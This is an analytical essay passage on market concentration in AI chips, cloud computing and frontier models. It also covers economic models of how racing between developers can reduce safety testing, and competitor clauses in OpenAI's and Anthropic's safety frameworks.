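Other evidence suggests that entry works slowly. Dennis Mueller sorted 472 American firms into eight equal groups by their profits in 1949 and followed them until 1973. If competition had erased every early advantage, a firm that started in the top group would have had a 12.5 percent chance of being in that group later. The actual figure was 34 percent. Demsetz could reply that efficient firms stay profitable too, but Mueller's result is hard to reconcile with entry quickly competing away high profits.

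Contestability theory is most useful as a warning against counting only current sellers. Its conditions are at best partly met in frontier AI. A company that leaves the market can resell or rent out its chips, but it cannot recover what it spent on training a model that nobody wants. John Sutton later argued that firms' own spending on research can raise such sunk costs as a market grows.

### The same structure can support different conduct

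In 1979 Posner declared that rigorous price theory had ended the dispute between Harvard and Chicago. Richard Nelson replied that Posner was relying on textbooks from twenty years earlier. Nelson thought newer theory supported the old Harvard concerns better than it supported Chicago's conclusions.

Nelson was referring to work that studied what happens when firms don't all have the same information. Chicago economists had argued, for instance, that selling at a loss to drive out a rival was irrational. But if outsiders cannot observe a firm's costs, the firm may profit by cutting its price to convince them that its costs are low, so that they stay away. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, allowed economists to model such cases.

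It revived many of Bain's concerns about conduct, but not his belief that economists could infer conduct from structure. In this example, demand is the same as before, with a price of 100 minus total output, but there are only two firms, each with a cost of $10 a unit.

If the firms compete on price, and each can supply the whole market, all buyers go to the cheaper one. Each firm gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches $10 and neither makes a profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If the firms instead choose how much to produce and let the market set the price, as in the earlier example, each makes 30 units and the price is $40. This is Cournot competition. If they collude, they do best by limiting total output to 45 units, which raises the price to $55.

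The HHI is 5,000 in all three cases. The table gives the prices for other numbers of equal firms with the same costs.

| Number of firms | HHI | Firms compete on price | Firms choose quantities | Firms collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $55 | $55 | $55 |
| 2 | 5,000 | $10 | $40 | $55 |
| 5 | 2,000 | $10 | $25 | $55 |
| 20 | 500 | $10 | $14.29 | $55 |

Lee (2007), in *SCP, NEIO and Beyond*, gives a general formula for the average margin as a share of the price:

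average margin = (1 + λ) × *H* ÷ ε

Here ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price, and λ is how much a firm expects its rivals' output to change when it adds one unit of its own. In the two-firm example, λ is −1 when the firms compete on price, 0 when they choose quantities and 1 when they collude. So the effect of concentration on margins depends on conduct, and is zero when λ is −1. Researchers who related profits to concentration alone had to assume that concentration largely determined λ, which was what they hoped to find out.

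The outcome depends partly on details that a count of firms leaves out. Cement makers have to build capacity years ahead, so a model in which firms choose quantities may describe them fairly well. Sellers who can serve any number of customers at a posted price are closer to the model in which firms choose prices. Collusion depends on whether firms can catch one another cheating, as George Stigler stressed in his work on cartels.

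There are still good reasons to expect higher prices on average in concentrated markets, as the paradigm predicts. The price never falls in any column as the number of firms shrinks, and collusion is much less likely among twenty firms than between two, so the $55 in the bottom row is mostly a theoretical possibility. But structure limits which conduct is possible and rarely determines which occurs, so knowing that a particular market has two firms isn't enough to predict whether the price will be $10 or $55.

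There is no reason to think safety conduct is different in this respect. Two AI developers might both test for months if each expects the other to wait, or both release early if each expects the other to hurry.

### Studies of single industries

By the late 1980s many economists had gone back to studying one industry at a time, as Mason had preferred, but with formal models and better statistics. Timothy Bresnahan surveyed this work in a 1989 handbook chapter and called it the "new empirical industrial organization." Its practitioners try to estimate conduct instead of assuming it.

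In the two-firm example, suppose an economist knows the demand and sees a price of $40, but doesn't know the firms' costs. If the firms are competing on price, their cost must be $40 a unit. If they are choosing quantities, it must be $10. If they are colluding fully, it would have to be minus $20, which is absurd, so the economist can rule out full collusion.

The economist needs a change in the market to tell the other two possibilities apart. Suppose a substitute disappears and buyers become less sensitive to price. They still want 60 units at $40, but the price in dollars is now 160 minus twice the quantity. If the firms have a cost of $40 and compete on price, they will keep charging $40. If they have a cost of $10 and choose quantities, they will cut output and the price will rise to $60. Whether the price changes therefore shows how the firms are behaving, even though their number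 and shares stay the same.

A regression across industries compares markets that differ in costs, demand and conduct all at once, so an economist cannot tell which difference caused a high profit. Ravenscraft showed with simulated data that the resulting errors can go in either direction. In Pautler's summary, a researcher may find monopoly power where none exists or miss it where it does, depending on which theory is true and what the regression leaves out.

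Bresnahan had applied the approach to American cars in a 1987 study. Car sales were unusually high in 1955 and prices unusually low. He found that a model of collusion best fit the data for 1954 and 1956, and a model of competition best fit 1955. The same few companies dominated the market in all three years, so a change in structure cannot easily explain the price war.

Marvel's gasoline data suggest something similar, though less clearly. Among the higher-priced stations, the relation between concentration and price disappeared from 1965 to 1967 and then returned. Marvel thought that sellers had begun to collude in 1965, which would have made prices similar everywhere, and that the collusion later broke down. Pautler warns that competition could also explain a weak relation between concentration and price.

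Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton argued for this kind of work in *Do Increasing Markups Matter?* (2019). They described the structure-conduct-performance approach as long "discredited" within the field. But they thought broad data on concentration, prices and markups (the ratio of price to the cost of one more unit) could provide a starting description and show which industries deserve closer study, provided nobody treated the correlations as causal.

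The newer methods need detailed data on prices and sales, and their results can depend on what the economist assumes about demand. Results for one industry may not apply to another. Lee notes that these studies have never been as numerous as the older ones, and that the paradigm remained influential in research on developing countries, where such data were scarce.

Economists have nonetheless accumulated enough studies of individual industries to look for patterns. *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power* (Miller, 2024) reviewed studies that followed particular industries over long periods. In these studies, technological advances mattered a great deal, while weak antitrust enforcement did not appear to have contributed to greater market power.

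### The return of structural presumptions

American merger policy has moved partway back toward structure. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it issued the 2023 merger guidelines, had argued in a 2017 article about Amazon that regulators paid too much attention to short-term prices and too little to the structure of markets. Other scholars and activists who wanted stronger action against monopoly argued much the same. Michael Kades, a Justice Department official, said that modern theory and evidence supported the guidelines' presumption against mergers in concentrated markets, which he called "more than good law" and "good policy," ION Analytics reported.

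According to Crowell's *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines With Significant Changes*, the agencies' draft guidelines would have presumed that a merger between a supplier and its customer was unlawful if it could close off half the market to rivals. The final version has no formal market-share presumption for such mergers. Ferguson kept the guidelines in 2025, citing the need for stability between administrations, and Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines* reports that the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief took the same position.

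Judges have had to adjust less, because the Supreme Court endorsed a presumption of this kind in 1963. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) found that courts cited the new guidelines almost entirely for principles already in earlier versions, most prominently the structural presumption.

An economist can reject Bain's inference and still accept a presumption about mergers, because it matters how a market became concentrated. In the example with six firms, two firms grew by cutting their costs, and the price fell from $40 to $36. Suppose instead that two of the original six merge, which lowers their cost from $30 to $26 a unit. The HHI, calculated from their shares before the merger, rises from 1,667 to 2,222, enough to trigger the presumption. The merged firm earns $225 a day, compared with $200 for the two separately, but the price rises to $41.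 Their cost would have to fall to $20 to keep the price at $40. The firms can still try to rebut the presumption by proving savings that large.

Critics think even this gives structure too much weight. Truth on the Market's *Are Markups Really SO Bad?* (2023) argues that nothing about market power or efficiency can be inferred from concentration, and that markups are a better measure. The research group ICLE complained that the guidelines emphasize concentration over actual harm. PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far* points out that the agencies kept their 1982 thresholds through the 1990s even though these did not reflect which mergers they challenged.

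The first criticism is right about concentration as a measure of market power, but it goes too far if it rules out using concentration to screen mergers. An agency has to decide quickly which mergers to investigate, and economists usually have to estimate markups with the demanding methods described above because firms don't publish the cost of one more unit. A rough indicator that the companies can rebut is defensible for that purpose. Concentration would be much harder to defend as a way of judging how a company already behaves.

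The FTC now also uses the merger guidelines for AI deals. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports that Michael Franchak, a lawyer at the agency, considers them helpful because the industry is so volatile. Mason and the officials who drafted the 1968 guidelines had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about fast-changing industries.

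## How concentrated chips, cloud and frontier models are

A claim that the AI industry is concentrated may refer to chips, cloud computing or models, and a market share means something different in each of these layers. Nvidia designs chips, which other companies manufacture. Cloud companies install the chips in data centers and rent them out, and developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use them to train and run models. Some firms, Google above all, work in several layers.

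### Chip design

The most often quoted figure for Nvidia's market share is about 90 percent. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, gives that share for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, but the figure is for 2023. A 90 percent share implies an HHI of at least 8,100. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, put Nvidia's share of AI chips at 80 to 92 percent, which implies an HHI of at least 6,400. Their source for the 92 percent is an article about add-in graphics boards, most of which go into personal computers.

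Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip shipments in the last quarter of 2025, measures shipments by computing power rather than number of chips. It uses H100 equivalents, which are calculated by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

| Designer | H100 equivalents shipped | Share | Contribution to HHI |
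|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 4,290 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 8 |

The index comes to about 4,800, roughly what two equal firms would produce.

The inputs to a calculation like this are rough. The research group Epoch AI tracks the same five designers in the same unit, and its *AI Chip Sales* says the estimates are often off by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction. If the figure for Google's shipments were off by that much, the index would be between 4,400 and 5,300. The calculation also leaves out smaller designers. If they made up a tenth of the total, the index would still be about 3,900, more than twice the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

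Much of the gap between 65 and 90 percent comes from how the market is defined. The chips that Google, Amazon and Huawei design for AI are not GPUs. Excluding them leaves only Nvidia and AMD in the table and raises Nvidia's share to 93 percent and the index to about 8,700. There was a reasonable case for leaving Google out in 2025, when it was the only direct customer for its own chips, but that case is now weaker. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it planned to buy Google's chips, and Oracle became the first other major cloud company to offer them. Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), published in November.

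China's market for data-center AI chips is also concentrated, but Nvidia doesn't dominate it. Nvidia's share fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei had 28 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Those two shares alone give an index of 1,940. American export restrictions keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. IDC counted chips rather than computing power, so its shares are hard to compare with those in the table.

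### Chip manufacture

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon compete in chip design, but TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes the main AI chips for all four. The Machine Behind AI's *Chip Design*, an unsigned online guide, also lists TSMC as the manufacturer of Microsoft's chip. If TSMC made everything in the table except Huawei's chips, it would have 97 percent of the market, and the index would be about 9,400. This share is inferred from who makes whose chips rather than measured, but only a large error would bring the index down to the level for chip design.

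Many of the companies that design their own chips depend on the same outside firms for help, so five designers amount to fewer than five independent sources of chips. The guide gives Broadcom, which works on Google's and Meta's chips, about 70 percent of the market for custom AI chips, and Marvell about 25 percent. If those shares are roughly right, the index for this market is at least 5,500.

### Cloud computing

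According to the OECD, the three largest cloud computing providers had 74 percent of the world market in 2023. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 percent of the $143 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026.

Microsoft's share was 20 percent, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off*, which leaves 47 percent for the other two. If Amazon and Google had split it evenly, the three companies would contribute

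23.5² + 23.5² + 20² = 1,505

Amazon was ahead, so the true figure is higher. Its share was 30 percent a year earlier and has fallen since. If Amazon had 30 percent and Google 17, the sum would rise to 1,589. If no other company had more than 5 percent, the rest of the market could add at most 33 × 5 = 165. The index would then be between 1,500 and about 1,750, just below the American threshold of 1,800.

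It is hard to say whether the market is becoming more concentrated. Küsters and Kullas give the top three a combined 63 percent for the second quarter of 2025, so their share seems to have grown by four points in a year. But over that year Amazon lost two points, Google gained two and Microsoft stayed at 20 percent, which should have left the total unchanged, so Synergy probably revised its earlier figures. It is clearer that the leaders' shares are becoming more equal. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that in the third quarter of 2026 Google's share was three points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's was three points lower. Anthropic and SpaceX also entered Synergy's top ten for the first time.

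General cloud spending includes websites, databases and much else that has little to do with AI, so data on who owns AI chips are more relevant. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at around 25 percent of what chip designers had sold since 2022. Even if the other four had equal shares, the index would be at least 1,150.

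These companies run many of their own products on the chips they own, so they don't sell access to all of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's use at 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably still gives less than half. The difficulty newcomers face is therefore not that the leading developers already use nearly all the chips.

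### Rivalry among model developers

In early 2024 Küsters and Kullas thought one winner would take most of the market for models. Two years later they found it much more competitive than they had expected. This is consistent with the OECD's data, in which the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453.

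Most of those 47 companies are not frontier developers, so the OECD also tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, which consists of the best model available at each price. Suppose there are four models:

| Model | Quality score | Price per million tokens | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $10.00 | Yes |
| B | 80 | $2.00 | Yes |
| C | 75 | $3.00 | No, because B is better and cheaper |
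| D | 50 | $0.10 | Yes |

(A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) The OECD found that the number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight over three years, and that models usually stayed there for only a few months. The eight include big technology companies and specialized newcomers, nearly all from the United States or China. But the maker of model D would count as one of the eight even if it could not build anything close to model A, so the number of companies competing to build the most capable models, which may also be the most dangerous, is probably smaller.

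Prices fell too, by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD's quality-adjusted figures. That fits strong competition but doesn't prove it, because even a monopolist lowers its price when its costs fall. In the earlier example where the price is 100 minus the quantity sold, a monopolist whose unit cost fell from $50 to $10 would cut its price from $75 to $55, or by 27 percent. Firms competing on price would cut theirs by the full 80 percent. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how far developers' costs fell. A customer's total bill may rise even as prices fall, since AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

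Frequent changes in which developer leads the frontier are better evidence of rivalry, because a secure monopolist would keep its lead. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic," which is consistent with rivalry because a few firms can compete hard, as the carmakers did in 1955.

### Why shares of the model market are hard to measure

Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines four measures of market share: revenue, token volume, downloads and web traffic. The choice of measure matters because developers distribute their models differently. Some publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. Others keep the weights closed and sell access over the internet.

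| Yardstick | What it tends to miss | Who comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Free use, and open-weight models that customers run themselves | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Tokens | Differences in price, and traffic on platforms that publish no data | DeepSeek, narrowly, on one hosting platform |
| Downloads | Every closed model | Chinese developers |
| Web traffic | Use inside other companies' software | ChatGPT |

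Market share can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by tokens or revenue. MIT Sloan describes Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue's study of OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models through one interface. Closed models accounted for close to 80 percent of the tokens but nearly 96 percent of the revenue, because they cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with 23 cents for open-weight models.

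Since then the token shares have reversed. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, open-weight models had 69.1 percent of the OpenRouter token volume that could be assigned to a named model. At the prices in Nagle and Yue's study, closed models would still take 78 percent of the money. MindStudio's *Open Weights vs Closed Weights* describes the same split between token use and spending on the hosting platform Vercel. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had 25.2 percent of tokens and Anthropic had 24.5 percent, but Anthropic and OpenAI took most of the money customers spent on running models.

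Nobody knows how well such platforms represent the market. Nagle and Yue thought OpenRouter handled about 1 percent of the world's usage. Activant Capital, an investment firm, says 5 to 10 percent, but also repeats a claim that the company Fireworks processes about nine times as many tokens as OpenRouter. If both figures were right, Fireworks would handle 45 to 90 percent of the world total, which is hard to believe. OpenRouter also attracts start-ups and people who like to switch models, so its data probably overstate how readily customers switch.

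Downloads are a poor measure of market share across all models because the public can't download Claude, so its share would be zero. They are more useful for comparing open-weight developers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) combined downloads with other measures of adoption for about 1,500 open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, then extended their lead.

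ChatGPT's share of the consumer chatbot market fell below 50 percent for the first time in June 2026, though it still had more than a billion monthly users (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). A share just under 50 percent alone adds almost 2,500 to the index. For coding tools, Küsters and Kullas cite a 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, of 42 percent for Claude and 21 percent for OpenAI, which gives at least 2,205. The two leading shares on Vercel give only 1,235. All three figures are lower bounds, but they show that an analyst could put the model market on either side of the 1,800 threshold with correct arithmetic.

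Competition lawyers normally define a market, calculate shares and then judge whether any firm has market power. Thomas argues that these steps merge into one when nobody can calculate the shares properly. The competition authority then has to study directly how competition works, for instance by surveying customers about which models they would switch to. Economists who studied single industries in the 1980s reached a similar conclusion about inferring conduct from structure.

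Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, adds that even accurate market shares can mislead. Many digital products are free, switching is easy and customers often use several at once, so a leader can lose its position quickly. Hovenkamp's examples in AI are DeepSeek and Grok, xAI's chatbot. Other evidence on switching is more mixed. Nagle and Yue found that customers often stayed with closed models when a cheaper open-weight model performed better, and estimated that this would cost them $24.8 billion in 2025.

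Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes replacing a single number with a dashboard of six indices: market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. For AI models, entry, innovation and mobility all look healthy on the OECD's evidence. How easily customers can switch is uncertain. Access to inputs is the weakest, because every developer needs chips and most need a cloud provider. Market power is hard to judge, because the cost of answering one more query reflects little of the cost of developing the model. The dashboard describes the market better than an HHI, but Aoki lets the indices' weights vary with the technology and over time, so two analysts with the same data could reach opposite conclusions.

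### Open-weight models

The industry has five serious competitors or dozens, depending partly on whether open-weight models belong in the same market as closed ones. In August 2026 the leading open-weight model, GLM 5.2, scored about as well on a broad index of abilities as OpenAI's GPT 5.2 had six months earlier, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). The gap is wider on some kinds of work than others. On professional tasks graded by experts, Anthropic's Fable 5 led the open-weight Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, according to NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*. That gap, the largest on any test both models had taken, corresponds to winning about 63 percent of direct comparisons.

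Kimi K3 is free to download, but running it takes at least eight machines with eight GPUs each, so most customers would have to pay someone else to run it. In *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, Constellation Research expects businesses to adopt open-weight models faster than they learn to host them. A business that buys a hosted open-weight model gets much the same kind of service as one that buys access to Claude. But the money may go to the host rather than the developer, which is another reason a developer's turnover can understate how much people use its models.

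The usual legal test for a separate market is whether a small price rise, often 5 percent, would drive away enough customers to be unprofitable. Closed models cost about eight times as much as open-weight ones in Nagle and Yue's data, but that doesn't prove the two are separate markets, since a better product can cost more and still lose customers if its price goes up. The shift toward open-weight models on OpenRouter suggests that many customers see them as alternatives to closed ones, though some of it may be new work that nobody would have paid to run on a closed model.

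How concentrated the market for models is probably depends on the task. For summarizing documents or sorting emails, a model six months behind the best is good enough, and dozens of developers compete. A customer who needs the strongest model for difficult research or programming has only a handful to choose from. A frontier developer that delays a release therefore has few rivals at the top, but others could match its existing models within months.

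### What kind of structure this is

| Layer | Date | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Late 2025 | About 9,400, by inference |
| Chip design | Late 2025 | About 4,800, or 8,700 for GPUs alone |
| Cloud infrastructure | Mid-2026 | About 1,500 to 1,750 |
| Models, by chatbot use | June 2026 | Almost 2,500 from ChatGPT alone |
| Models, by tokens on Vercel | Summer 2026 | At least 1,235 |

The evidence that the AI industry is concentrated is strongest for chips. Chip design is far above the threshold for concentration by every reasonable measure of the world market, and chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. For cloud computing, the claim rests on the combined share of three companies, which is large but fairly evenly divided. For models, it depends on the measure used and on which models count as rivals.

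Frontier AI development is best described as an oligopoly. Its suppliers are more concentrated than it is, and many cheaper competitors are close behind. Bain's picture of protected leaders fits it poorly, because the leading firms keep changing places and their prices keep falling. If concentration makes developers safer by giving them time to test, the number of frontier developers alone is a poor measure of how much time they have.

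## How racing to be first can reduce safety

A developer that spends another month testing a model gives its rivals a month to release theirs first. If the first company to offer a new ability wins most of the customers, that delay could lose the developer a lot of business, so it may test less than it would without rivals. The rivals face the same choice and may do the same. If they all test less, nobody is further ahead than before, and all the products are less safe. Every developer would prefer that nobody cut testing, but none can rely on the others not to.

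Externalities can make developers careless too, but a race can reduce safety even when the developer itself bears the whole cost of a failure.

### A worked example

The small model below is an illustration, and its numbers aren't estimates for the AI industry. Several equal firms compete for one prize, worth 1. Each firm chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which leaves it with a speed of 1 − *s*. Its chance of winning is its share of the total speed of all the firms. The winner's product works with probability *s*, and if it fails, nobody gets the prize. A firm's expected payoff is therefore

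*s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ total speed

Suppose two firms both choose a safety level of 0.90. Each has a speed of 0.10 and wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. If one firm lowers its safety to 0.77, its speed rises to 0.23, its chance of winning rises to 70 percent, and its expected payoff rises to 0.54. The other firm's expected payoff drops to 0.27, so it cuts its safety as well. The cuts stop when both firms reach 0.67. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own choice alone. Each firm still wins half the time, but its expected payoff is now only 0.33.

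The same reasoning works for any number of firms, *n*. When all have the same safety, a firm that speeds up slightly raises its chance of winning by (*n* − 1) ÷ [*n*²(1 − *s*)] per unit of speed, and each extra win is worth *s*. It also makes failure more likely in the 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when

*s* = *n* ÷ (2*n* − 1)

| Number of firms | Safety | Chance that the winner's product fails | Expected payoff of each firm |
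|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 44% | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 47% | 0.07 |

Safety never falls below 0.50 however many firms join, so adding a second firm causes two-thirds of the greatest possible loss of safety. Changes within an oligopoly affect safety much less. Going from three equal firms to two raises the HHI from 3,333 to 5,000 but raises safety by only 0.07.

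The first row makes monopoly look safer than it is. A monopolist in this model wins at any speed above zero, so it has no reason to hurry, but a real monopolist would rather earn money this year than next. The model also assumes that a monopolist's failures harm nobody else, so it leaves out externalities, which can make a monopolist careless too.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

A richer model leads to a different conclusion about oligopoly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

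Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters. If μ is small, a weak team can win by dropping its precautions, but if μ is large, most leads are too big to overcome that way.

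When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium is

*s* = μ ÷ (*en*)

as long as μ is less than *en*. Otherwise the teams take full precautions. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, and that is less likely in a crowded race. Each extra team therefore makes recklessness cheaper for all the others.

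With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three, 80 percent for five and 88 percent for eight. In the worked example, going from two firms to eight raised the risk by only 13 percentage points, because a firm in a large field gained less from speeding up. If μ is 2, two teams in Armstrong's model take no risks, and danger arises only when there are three or more. So whether changes within an oligopoly matter depends on how a developer's speed affects its chance of winning, which both models assume.

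Information makes the race more dangerous. The formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by cutting corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1, the runner-up would have to set its safety 0.3 below the leader's to overtake it, and would do so if that left any chance of avoiding disaster. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, which means a 70 percent risk of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could take full precautions.

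The number of teams matters here only because more teams make a close runner-up more likely. When μ is 2, the average lead is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. Two developers with nearly equal models could therefore be more dangerous than five with a clear leader. Market shares may not show how close the developers' technology is, since a company can have far more customers than a rival with equally good technology.

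More teams mean more risk, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. When skill matters enough, this effect outweighs the others. With an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8, but at that point the risk is only about 5 percent in either case.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would usually make the race safer. American merger policy is based on nearly the opposite presumption about competition in concentrated markets. Armstrong and colleagues also thought secrecy about capabilities could help, although it might make trust between teams harder to build. Frontier developers seem closest to the bottom row of the table, because they publish their models' test scores and can try one another's products.

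The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it ends when somebody wins. It fits a race for one decisive invention better than an industry where a new AI model takes the lead every few months.

### When being first matters less

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written from OpenAI, treats responsible development as a collective action problem, in which companies would all be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by not doing so. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable investment in safety, and companies that did this could still compete on everything else.

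Askell and colleagues were careful about the assumption that moving first is an advantage. A company that arrives later can learn from the leader's research, knows more about what customers want, and faces less uncertainty about regulation. Some research on other industries suggests that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first. If the same is true of AI, companies have less reason to trade safety for speed. Askell and colleagues therefore described their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios rather than a prediction.

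In the worked example with two firms, equilibrium safety rises from 0.67 to 0.86 if the runner-up can also sell a working product and earn half as much as the winner. That is a bigger improvement than going from eight firms to two.

Evidence on how much AI developers gain from being first is mixed. The best models are quickly overtaken, which suggests that a late developer can catch up. But Nagle and Yue found that customers are loyal to closed models, which suggests that winning customers early has some lasting value. Askell and colleagues pointed out that AI development may be a race without a finish line. If so, developers would still want to hurry to stay ahead, especially when the gap between them is small.

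Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, lawsuits and customers make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They expected all three to work less well for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who aren't customers, and a disaster could cost more than any company could pay. In 2019 there was also little regulation aimed at AI.

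They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose two developers each decide whether to test for two more months. They earn $100 million each if both test and $60 million each if both hurry. If only one hurries, it earns $120 million and the other earns $30 million. Each developer earns more by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and each earns $40 million less than if both had tested.

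| Factor | What it would mean in this case |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer thinks the other is more likely to test |
| Shared upside | Both earn more than $100 million if both test |
| Low exposure | A developer that tests alone earns more than $30 million |
| Low advantage | A developer that hurries alone earns less than $120 million |
| Shared downside | Both earn less than $60 million if both hurry |

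Trust can't help at first, because a developer earns more by hurrying even if its rival is certain to test. Suppose that fines and lost customers reduce the payoff from hurrying alone to $80 million. A developer will then test if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to test too. If testing alone earns $50 million instead of $30 million, that threshold falls to 33 percent.

Real developers interact repeatedly, so they can reward restraint and punish haste. Askell and colleagues noted that models with a single round therefore make cooperation look harder than it is, but that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single round.

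### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

Competition can lead a developer to cut corners on safety, but a developer that would have cut them anyway can also blame its rivals. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the developer would have done the same thing without rivals. Developers' frameworks for managing severe risks are a good place to start, because two of the most important ones explicitly mention competitors.

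OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company weaken its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

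OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is that its safeguards prevent less harm if criminals can already get the same help from an unprotected model. This reason does not concern lost sales, and a charity could give it too. But the clause would have no use if OpenAI had no rivals, so it shows that rivals influenced what the company promised, though not necessarily through a race for profit.

The third condition limits the damage. If two developers had this clause and both obeyed it, neither could undercut the other, because each would have to remain the more protective one. Standards could fall only if another developer behaved worse, which becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. If each rival independently had a 10 percent chance of releasing an unprotected dangerous model, a company would have a 10 percent chance of facing such a release with one rival and a 52 percent chance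 with seven. Unlike the race in the worked example, this effect depends heavily on the number of developers even within an oligopoly.

Anthropic made a larger change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The first version, from 2023, had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor quoted an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

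Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explains this change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

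Some of its remaining commitments depend on competitors:

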